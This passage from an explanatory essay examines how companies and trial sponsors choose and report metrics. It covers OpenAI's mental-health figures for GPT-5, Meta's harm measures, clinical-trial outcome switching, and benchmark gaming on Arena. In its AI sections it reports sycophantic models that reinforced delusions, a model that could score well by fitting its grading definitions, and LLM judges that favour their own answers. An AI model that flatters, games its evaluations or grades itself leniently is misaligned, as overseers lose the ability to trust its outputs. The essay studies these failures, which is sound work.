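OpenAI also announced that its October update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It had measured the improvement in several ways, with quite different results:

| Subject of conversation | Reduction in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Reduction on automated tests, compared with August's GPT-5 | Reduction in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
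|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The automated reductions can be calculated from OpenAI's published scores. On the mental health test, for example, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than August's GPT-5, and they saw only difficult conversations, so their ratings do not contradict the larger reductions. But the size of the measured improvement depends on the comparison. OpenAI put the live-use range in its headline and reported the clinicians' ratings further down.

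The two largest reductions in the table also come from tests that were likely to make the older model look bad. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its new tests of mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled poorly, then ran them on the August model. If two models are equally safe overall but make mistakes on different questions, the second will score much better on a test made up mainly of questions the first gets wrong. Hard cases are useful for finding faults, and OpenAI warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. But the jump from 27% to 92% probably overstates how much safer ChatGPT became.

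OpenAI used the same definitions of good and bad responses to train the model and to grade it. The model could therefore score better by learning to meet those definitions, without helping distressed people as much as the scores suggest. Data on what happened to users afterwards would be better evidence, but it would be hard to collect and very private.

### Requests for more data, and later evidence

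Two weeks before OpenAI published these figures, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. Adler, the former safety lead, asked for proof and for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. He pointed out that OpenAI had given no earlier rates of psychosis or suicidal thinking among its users. Its improvement figures measured ChatGPT's responses, not whether more or fewer users were in distress than in the spring, when people were talking to the sycophantic versions.

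OpenAI cautioned that future figures might not be comparable with these because its definitions and tools would change. The company could reduce this problem by applying both the old and new methods to the same sample of conversations whenever it makes a change. Readers could then see how much of any rise or fall came from the change in method.

When OpenAI offered grants of $5,000 to $100,000 for research on AI and mental health, UC Riverside's *Beware OpenAI's grantwashing* (2025) argued that the company was withholding what researchers needed most, its data on how people use its products. The grants were also small compared with the median of $642,918 for a research project at the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024. OpenAI could hardly release conversations about suicide without seriously risking users' privacy, but it had other ways to help researchers.

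In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and gave anonymised patterns, but not the conversations, to Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour (Axios, 2026). Transluce used the patterns to make 157 simulated users more realistic, then ran more than 50,000 conversations between these users and 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for a group of older models that included GPT-4o. These results support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, and they come from tests that OpenAI did not design. Transluce could reach the older models only through the interface for software developers, so ChatGPT's users may have experienced GPT-4o somewhat differently. Some newer models still helped with creative writing that seemed to be about a user's own suicide.

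Simulated conversations cannot show how many real people are in distress, and OpenAI's next updates gave no new estimate. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported 900 million weekly users and described new safety features. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, reported that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. OpenAI did not give the starting score, so the rise could have been, for example, from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

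More than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share with signs of psychosis or mania had stayed at 0.07%, the number affected would have grown from 560,000 to at least 700,000.

### Meta's two measures of harm

Meta, which owns Instagram, has long published a share-of-views measure, called prevalence, that is similar to Pinterest's. For the third quarter of 2021, its Community Standards Enforcement Report put bullying and harassment at five or six of every 10,000 views on Instagram. The same year, Instagram's researchers asked users about their experiences on the platform in the previous seven days. According to a complaint that a group of US states filed in 2023, about 28% said they had witnessed bullying and about 8% said they had been its target.

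In October 2021, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant on Instagram, sent survey results to Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders. In the survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance within a single week. Béjar wanted the company to set goals for reducing the harm teenagers said they experienced, instead of relying on prevalence. He described the results publicly to a US Senate subcommittee two years later.

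Both sets of numbers can be correct. Over a week, a small share of views can affect a larger share of users, and the same is true of messages. If 5.5 of every 10,000 views are of bullying, and the bullying is spread at random, someone who views 600 posts and comments has a 28% chance of seeing at least one instance. Real bullying is not spread at random, so this calculation shows only that the two figures are compatible.

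Meta's prevalence metric counted content that broke its written rules, while the survey asked users about their experiences. A stranger can make a 14-year-old deeply uncomfortable with a polite message that breaks no rule. But people answering a survey may misremember when something happened, or describe an ordinary argument as bullying. Meta replied to Béjar that prevalence and surveys measure different things, and that surveys had led it to create features such as warnings about hurtful comments. This is a fair defence of using both measures, but a weaker one of publishing prevalence regularly while keeping the survey results inside the company.

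In a New Mexico trial that ended in March 2026, jurors considered whether specific safety statements by Zuckerberg and two other Meta executives had misled users, according to Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. They also considered a list of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including the prevalence of content about teenage suicide and the company's trouble keeping children under 13 off its platforms. The state's case drew on an undercover investigation and internal company documents.

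The jury found that Meta had violated parts of the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state had accused the company of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and the platforms' effects on children's mental health (Associated Press, *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, 2026). The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal (TheWrap, *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*, 2026). A company can publish accurate figures and still mislead people by withholding information that would change their minds, so the verdict does not mean that Meta miscalculated its prevalence figures.

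### Automated risk reviews at Meta

Meta has also given its product teams a larger part in judging risks before launch. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of new features. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually receive an immediate decision with a list of requirements, and then confirm that it had met them. NPR also reported that Meta was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

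Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing those decisions, and still using human expertise for new or complex issues. There is a good case for this, since reviewers who spend less time on trivial changes have more time for dangerous ones. But it depends on recognising which changes are low-risk, and for that the system must rely largely on the product team's questionnaire answers. Even an honest team can misjudge a change. OpenAI, for example, did not announce its April update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle".

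## Changing endpoints in clinical trials

The sponsor of a clinical trial is the company or institution that starts it and takes responsibility for it. When a drug company sponsors a trial of its own product and chooses how to measure success, it has much the same conflict of interest as a product team that chooses its own monitoring metrics. People in medicine have worked on this problem for decades, and researchers have checked how well the remedies work.

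### How a sponsor could choose a favourable endpoint

An endpoint is an outcome that investigators use to judge whether a treatment works or causes harm. They name one or two primary endpoints as the main test and choose the size of the trial based on them. They usually list a dozen or so secondary endpoints as well. A composite endpoint counts patients who suffer any of several events, such as death, stroke or heart attack. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as cholesterol, that stands in for an outcome patients care about.

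Composites and surrogates have legitimate uses. Deaths can be so rare that a trial would need tens of thousands of patients to detect a difference, so researchers combine them with other events in a composite. Cholesterol can serve as a surrogate because it changes in weeks, while heart disease takes years. But both also let researchers choose an endpoint that makes a drug look better. Suppose a heart drug prevents 30 hospital admissions and causes five extra deaths. If each event happens to a different patient, a composite of deaths and admissions falls by 25, and the drug looks protective.

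A surrogate endpoint can improve while patients' health gets worse. The drug torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol, but those who took it with a statin died at a rate 58% higher than those who took the statin alone, according to figures in *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints* (2015).

A sponsor could also measure many outcomes, wait for the results, and present the best one as the main test. Researchers call this outcome switching, which means changing, adding or dropping an outcome after the trial has begun without telling readers. The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will look good by chance, as with a dashboard of 20 metrics.

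### Comparing plans with publications

Readers need a dated record of the original plan to detect a changed endpoint. In 2004 Chan and colleagues compared trial protocols, the plans that investigators write beforehand, with the articles that followed. Investigators had changed, omitted or introduced at least one primary outcome in 51 of 82 trials (62%), according to *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* summarises earlier research in which the odds that investigators fully reported an outcome were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high when it was statistically significant.

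Commercial funding does not explain all selective reporting. In a second 2004 study, Chan and colleagues found at least one unreported measure of benefit in 42 of 48 government-funded trials. Chan (2008), in *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, called selective reporting a systemic problem that also affects trials with no commercial input. Academic investigators also benefit from positive results, which are easier to publish and better for their careers.

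The main remedy was registration. A US law of 1997 created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database where investigators enter a trial's primary and secondary outcomes. Leading journals later refused to publish trials that investigators had not registered before enrolling patients. The CONSORT reporting guidelines added a rule that the final article must report every pre-specified outcome and explain any change.

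Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether five leading journals enforced that rule. They took all 67 trials the journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each article with the trial's protocol or, if no pre-trial protocol was public, with its registry entry. They counted disclosed changes as correct reporting, but investigators had still correctly reported only 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones. Investigators had also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without disclosing them.

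Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

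The New England Journal of Medicine had the best record on primary outcomes but published none of the letters. Its editors told the team they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although CONSORT listed the journal as a supporter. They also said any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and registration. Goldacre and colleagues had found that this comparison took one to seven hours per trial.

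JAMA's editors said that errors in registry entries were mainly a matter for the people who run the registries. Both journals cited lack of space, which is hard to reconcile with the unplanned outcomes they printed. Annals editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because investigators sometimes learn that their original outcome was a poor one. That is true, but CONSORT already allows such changes as long as investigators disclose them.

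Some replies contained plain mistakes. In a hepatitis trial, investigators had promised to report whether the virus was undetectable four weeks after treatment ended, but editors at the New England Journal pointed to a figure for the fourth week of treatment.

The 87% figure counts trials that prompted a letter, not trials with serious distortion. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge motives or harm to patients, and many of the discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes. By a stricter measure, 13 of the 67 trials left at least one primary outcome unreported.

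### Did registration reduce positive results?

If registration stops investigators from choosing a favourable outcome after seeing the results, fewer trials should show a benefit once registration becomes standard. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this pattern in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered before publication, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onwards were registered before publication, and two (8%) showed a significant benefit on that outcome.

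In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other cardiovascular outcome. If the investigators had been free to make those their primary outcomes, about half of the later trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

The type of endpoint changed along with registration. The earlier trials relied more on surrogates, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery. In a rough sort of the primary outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used surrogates, against four of the 25 later ones. This difference explains little of the fall in the success rate, even though surrogates are usually easier to improve than survival. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the success rate still dropped from seven of 14 to one of 21. If the earlier success rates for each kind of endpoint had continued,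 about 52% of the later trials would have succeeded.

The timing of registration is a bigger difficulty. Twelve of the 25 later trials began before the 1997 law, so their investigators could not have registered their outcomes in ClinicalTrials.gov at the start. Registering before publication may still have restrained them, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrols.

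Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. Investigators used placebos about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparison treatments do not account for the fall. Industry support was very common in the later trials and would be expected to push results the other way. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so new treatments had less to add. The institute had also become more closely involved in running trials, and may have favoured questions whose answers were uncertain. Kaplan and Irvin declined to claim that registration caused the fall.

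Results from other trials also suggest that something besides registration contributed to the fall that Kaplan and Irvin found. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) favoured the new treatment on the primary outcome, well above the 8% for the institute's later heart trials. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) reports that fertility trials without a significant primary result rose from three of five in 2010–2015 to nine of 12 in 2021–2025, long after registration became routine. Those numbers are too small to establish a trend, but the trials had also grown much larger, which makes lucky results less likely. Registration probably contributed to the fall as well, though nobody can say how much.

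### EXCEL and the definition of a heart attack

An investigator can also influence a result without switching endpoints, by choosing how to define an event. In the EXCEL trial, half of about 1,900 patients with a narrowed left main coronary artery received stents, small tubes that hold the artery open, and the other half had bypass surgery. Abbott, which makes stents, paid for the trial. The primary endpoint was a composite of death, stroke and heart attack.

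Both procedures can injure the heart, and an injured heart releases an enzyme called CK-MB into the blood. EXCEL's protocol counted a heart attack around the time of the procedure mainly when CK-MB rose to ten times the normal limit, whichever treatment the patient had received. The more common "universal" definition accepts smaller rises but requires other evidence, such as changes on a heart trace, and sets different limits for stents and surgery. The investigators had listed it in the protocol as a secondary outcome. They left it out of their main articles in 2016 and 2019, and published the comparison in 2020:

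| Definition of a heart attack around the procedure | Stents | Bypass surgery |
|---|---|---|
| EXCEL protocol | 34 of 935 (3.6%) | 56 of 923 (6.1%) |
| Universal | 37 of 935 (4.0%) | 20 of 923 (2.2%) |

The protocol definition made surgery look worse. Under the universal definition, the composite endpoint favoured surgery, with 102 events against 141 for stents, according to The Hospitalist's *Is the tide turning on the ‘grubby’ affair of EXCEL*. In *How should procedure-related myocardial infarction be defined, and does it matter?* (2020), Gregg Stone, who led the trial, called the definition a "make or break" decision that may determine whether a study is positive or negative.

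The dispute became public in 2019, when the chair of the trial's surgical committee, the Oxford surgeon David Taggart, took his name off the five-year article. He argued that a single CK-MB limit for both treatments penalises surgery, because surgeons handle the heart more, which raises CK-MB even when the patient has not had a true heart attack. BBC's *Surgeons withdraw support for heart disease advice* reported leaked data showing 80% more heart attacks with stents under the universal definition. Europe's association of heart surgeons then withdrew its support for guidelines that recommended either treatment for patients with less complex disease.

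The EXCEL leadership (2019) replied that they had fixed the definition at the start, with the surgeons' agreement, and never changed it. They had wanted to avoid a bias against stents, since doctors may miss the symptoms that the universal definition relies on when a patient is sedated and in pain from surgery. They also said that only large enzyme rises had been shown to predict death. They could not report results under the universal definition, they said, because it uses a different blood marker, troponin, which hospitals had measured in only a minority of patients.

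In *Response by David Taggart, MD, PhD to the EXCEL Statement*, Taggart (2020) countered that the universal definition allows CK-MB when troponin is missing, and that the investigators had CK-MB data for most patients. He had earlier claimed that they changed the definition midway, and he now argued that leaving out one of two promised definitions amounted to a change.

The 2020 analysis partly supported each side. Heart attacks under the protocol definition predicted later death after both treatments. Those under the universal definition predicted it strongly after surgery but not after stents, which supports the investigators' doubts about using that definition to compare the two. But readers could weigh that argument only once they had both sets of figures, and the European guidelines had to be written without those figures.

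The two sides also disagreed about deaths. After five years, 13.0% of the stent group had died, compared with 9.9% of the surgery group. The published conclusion was that the treatments did not differ significantly on the composite endpoint, which Taggart thought dangerously played down the deaths. The investigators answered that death was one of about 35 secondary outcomes, that the trial was too small to test for a difference in deaths, and that many of the extra deaths came from cancer and infection years later. Later evidence favours the investigators' caution. Cardiovascular News' *Meta-analysis shows comparable rates of mortality at 10-years* (2026) reports no significant difference in deaths over ten years in pooled data from four trials, although EXCEL supplied only five years of follow-up.

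Taggart's criticism of the statistical test is harder to answer. At three years, the investigators tested whether stents could be worse than surgery by more than 4.2 percentage points on the composite. At five years, they tested whether the two treatments differed at all. The five-year estimate favoured surgery by 2.8 points, with a plausible range from 0.9 points in favour of stents to 6.5 in favour of surgery. That range includes zero, so the difference was not significant. It also extends beyond 4.2, so stents would have failed the original test.

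All four principal investigators had declared payments from stent makers to themselves or their institutions, which the rules permitted. Two academic research organisations handled the data and analysis, and the investigators say Abbott asked only for corrections of typographical errors. People with a financial tie to one treatment helped decide how to count its failures, though none of this shows that money affected the definition.

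### How data monitoring committees work

Investigators in many trials do not know which treatment is doing better until the end, because that knowledge could influence how they treat patients or analyse results. A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, checks during the trial whether patients in one group are dying. An expert group proposed such committees to the US National Heart Institute in 1967, arguing that people close to a trial could not be fully objective about its early results.

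The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the current model in a 2024 draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*. The draft is still not final, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* from Advarra, a company that sells services to sponsors. FDA strongly recommends a data monitoring committee where patients risk death or serious illness, but requires one only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent.

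The sponsor, or a steering committee that usually includes its representatives, appoints the members of a trial's data monitoring committee. Most are doctors or trial experts, and at least one is a statistician. The sponsor pays them, but they should have no other continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment, but warns against defining independence too narrowly, because the most knowledgeable researchers have often worked with companies in their field.

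Before anyone examines the early results, the committee and sponsor agree on a written charter that sets when the committee will meet, what data it will see and what it may recommend. A separate statistician then prepares the comparison between the treatment groups. In an open session, the committee can discuss recruitment and missing data with the sponsor. In a closed session, only the committee and the statistician see how many patients in each group have died, fallen ill or improved.

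The committee most often recommends continuing the trial unchanged. It can also recommend a lower dose, tighter rules on who may enrol, a warning to participants or a pause. It can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment is harmful, clearly effective or very unlikely to prove useful. It usually needs less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The committee should not redesign the trial after seeing the results or decide which events count as heart attacks, because it knows which group is doing better. A separate committee that does not know which treatment each patient received can classify the events.

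The sponsor makes the final decision. FDA asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation to it, and the law requires them to report some of the underlying findings. According to OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting*, FDA issued two final guidances on safety reporting in December 2025, one for sponsors and one for investigators.

EXCEL had a monitoring board, but its advisory role limited what it could do. In March 2016 the board saw that deaths in the stent group were rising above those in the other group after three years. Its chair, Lars Wallentin, wanted the European guideline committee to know, and in September 2017 he asked Stone for an updated analysis of deaths. A month later the investigators declined, saying that the trial could not test mortality reliably and that they would disclose the data after four years. Wallentin deferred to them. Stone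 presented the four-year figures in September 2018, three weeks after the guidelines came out. The investigators point out that the board had always recommended continuing the trial, but doctors elsewhere can need a trial's data even when the trial is safe to continue.

In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a large trial, based on an interim analysis of 141 cases among 32,449 participants (BioSpace, *U.S. Officials*). Another board then told both the company and US government agencies that the announcement might rest on outdated data. Early the next day, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the concern public (Gale, 2021). The board's own estimate was 69% to 74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021).

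Vaccine efficacy is the percentage by which vaccination reduces the risk of disease. A vaccinated person keeps 21% of the original risk if efficacy is 79%, and 26% to 31% if it is 69% to 74%. The remaining risk would be about a quarter to a half higher than AstraZeneca's figure implied. CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reported that the company agreed to give the board its latest data. Within days, the company announced a revised figure of 76%. The vaccine worked well on any of these estimates. The board could challenge the original announcement because it had seen newer data than the company had published, and the challenge had force because a public agency repeated it.

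### What registration failed to stop

Registration made outcome switching easier to detect but did not end it. When Hannink and colleagues compared 152 surgical trials with their registry entries in 2013, they found discrepancies in the outcomes of 75. Only 21 of those discrepancies favoured a statistically significant result, so some of the rest may have been carelessness. Goldacre and colleagues found one trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, two in registries and one in a protocol, all from the same period. An investigator with three plans can claim to have followed the plan by citing whichever one matches the reported outcomes.

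Registration also doesn't show whether a planned endpoint is a good one. EXCEL's investigators fixed their definition in advance and kept to it. The omitted secondary outcome was also in a public protocol, but it drew wide attention only after an insider's objection and a leak. Checking is slow, and neither registries nor journals have done it reliably.

AI monitoring adds difficulties that trials mostly avoid. Investigators test a drug whose formula stays the same, compare the patients who take it with a control group, and stop on a planned date. The cleaning company might change its chatbot every week. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful and staff read a random 2,000 transcripts a week, they will find two harmful ones on average. They will find four or more in about one week in seven by chance, and could easily blame an update. Combining several weeks would give a steadier figure,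 but it would cover several versions of the chatbot. The company will also often lack a control group, unless it runs an A/B test.

A rigid monitoring plan would also make it harder to respond to new kinds of harm. For example, a company that had fixed its metrics before anyone worried about sycophancy would need to add a metric for it. A registered monitoring plan for AI could borrow two partial solutions from medicine. CONSORT lets investigators change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change. In an adaptive trial, investigators specify beforehand which results will trigger which changes.

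Monitoring committees would be harder for AI companies to copy, because a group that meets every few months cannot review weekly releases. The FDA acknowledges a similar problem in short trials, where patients may finish treatment before a committee can meet. It suggests pausing before each dose increase, or appointing an independent monitor who can act faster. An AI company could likewise pause before giving an update to more users, but each pause would delay the launch, and the company judges its product team by that launch.

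## Selective reporting in machine learning

AI developers seldom publish a plan before they test a model, so a reader who sees an impressive score can't tell how many other tests the developer ran or which results it left out. Readers of a published clinical trial, by contrast, can usually look up its registered plan.

Questionable research practices make results look better but fall short of fraud. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) catalogues examples, including weak baselines, selectively chosen benchmarks, unreported runs and contaminated test data.

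A baseline is the older method that a new one is supposed to beat. Suppose a baseline model scores 70% with its default settings and 76% after a week of adjustment, while a new model scores 75% after a week of adjustment. A developer who adjusts only the new model can report a gain of five points, although the baseline is slightly better when both are adjusted.

Developers can report only the benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, on which their model does well. They often have a plausible reason for leaving one out, since a coding assistant doesn't need to write poetry. Developers can also train a model several times from different random starting points and report only the highest-scoring run, whose score is inflated by luck.

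Contamination happens when test questions get into a model's training data. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a test and can solve 60% of the remaining questions, it will score 68%. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, describes an experiment in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021, but not easy problems posted later. The newer problems were no harder, so the model had probably seen the older ones in training. Developers can contaminate a test without meaning to, because they collect training text from the web, where many test questions have been copied. The review also found that developers rarely report whether they checked for contamination.

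### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A public leaderboard should prevent some of this, because someone other than the developer runs the test. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators, LMArena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports players. It gives each model a strength, π, and assumes that:

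chance that model A beats model B = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

Arena reports these strengths on a scale where a model that leads another by *d* points has a 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) chance of beating it. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of two million contests between 243 models from 42 developers. Several of them had an interest in the results because they work for Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard. The team began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

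"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, reported that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private variants on the site's main leaderboard between January and March 2025, shortly before it launched Llama 4. Google had ten in the same period. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

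To test how much selective reporting could raise a score, researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling LMArena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and models from four other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores was ordinary chance. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score still gets to keep the lucky one. LMArena's stronger argument is that new users keep voting after a model's release, and their votes pull a lucky score back towards its true value. LMArena estimates that a developer who ran 50 private tests would gain about 11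 points after 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of contests against an equal model, and that the gain would then fade to nothing.

Singh and colleagues' simulations leave the size of the effect uncertain. One passage puts the gain at about 100 points from ten variants, and another puts it at about 50 points from 20. As LMArena notes, the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, a figure the researchers chose.

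Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but real differences between variants remain. LMArena sees these differences as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model. This is reasonable if Arena's voters want what other users need. But the GPT-4o update also won an A/B test with users, and a developer that picks whichever of 27 variants voters like most could easily pick the most flattering one.

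### Unequal access to Arena's data

Developers can also learn from the questions that Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%. On some days a single model from either company took part in up to 34% of contests, while the highest rate for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. A company that runs its own model sees every question users put to it, while a company whose model runs on another firm's servers may have to ask for a sample.

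LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also disputes the study's figure for open models, which others can download, and puts their share at 40.9% rather than about 9%. Much of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The 9% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues separately attribute 29.7% to models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, which brings their combined figure to 38.6%.

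Questions from one month are useful the next because people repeat them. In January, users repeated 7.3% of the December 2024 questions word for word. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on the same amount of text but varied the share that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

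| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became twice as likely to win on Arena-style questions and no better at general knowledge. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test graded by an AI model, so the result is weak evidence about a live leaderboard with human voters. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. However, a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data, as Goodhart's law would suggest. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can raise a closely related score, but not how many places a developer would gain on Arena itself.

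### Llama 4 and the new rules

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and people soon noticed that the version on LMArena's leaderboard was not the one they could download. Meta's launch announcement had credited the leaderboard score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", but readers could easily miss what that meant. LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted both statements on his blog.

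LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the downloadable version to its rankings. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautioned that the gaps between models were often tiny. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reported that a Meta executive denied manipulating the scores. Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). He was on bad terms with the company by then, but he was well placed to know.

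The model itself was respectable. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time. Outsiders could correct the record within about a week because Meta had published the weights, which let anyone test the released model. This would have been much harder if only Meta could run it.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena for five changes. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) meet some of them:

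| Singh and colleagues' request | Arena's rules as of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, within the system's capacity |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models in the contests that would most reduce uncertainty | Chances are "typically uniform", with adjustments for new and leading models |
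| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also now requires developers who want a score at launch to confirm in writing that they will release the same model they tested. Since September 2025, it has labeled any model that its developer first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These rules address the Llama 4 problem and warn readers that a score may reflect luck, but they still let a developer withhold 26 results and publish one.

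LMArena denies that it had an unstated policy favouring large companies. It says that it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI. But in its reply LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, and that statement now appears in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Smaller developers may not have known that they could ask to do this.

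Arena has since had to fix its own metrics. Until September 2026, its "steerability" score for AI agents measured only how well a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model therefore had more chances to earn credit the more mistakes it made, and earned no credit if it made none. When Arena changed the formula, it explained why and promised to publish recalculated scores.

### AI models as judges

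In October 2026 Arena began using a language model to judge whether an agent's failed computer commands were the agent's own fault, because its fixed rules had sometimes misjudged this. Many developers use such judges to save labour. A company's model may favour its own answers when it acts as the judge.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, found some sign that language models favour their own answers when acting as judges. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng trained models to recognise their own summaries and found that the better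 a model became at this, the more it preferred them.

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) using mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answer was right. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. The models still tended to favour their own answers when those were wrong, although having them reason at length before judging reduced this tendency. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the size of the bias may have changed.

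The finding matters most for harm metrics, which often concern the cases a model gets wrong. If the cleaning company's chatbot wrongly advises a customer that bleach and descaler are safe to mix, the same model will probably approve that advice when it grades the transcript. A grading model from another company might catch the error, unless both models learned it from the same websites.

Human voters have related biases. In May 2026 Arena reported that when it inserted a contest into an ongoing conversation, models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier answers. Arena estimated this advantage from the votes and adjusted the scores to remove it. A company can correct an AI judge's scores in the same way if it has enough human grades to compare them with.

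### Who owned the FrontierMath problems

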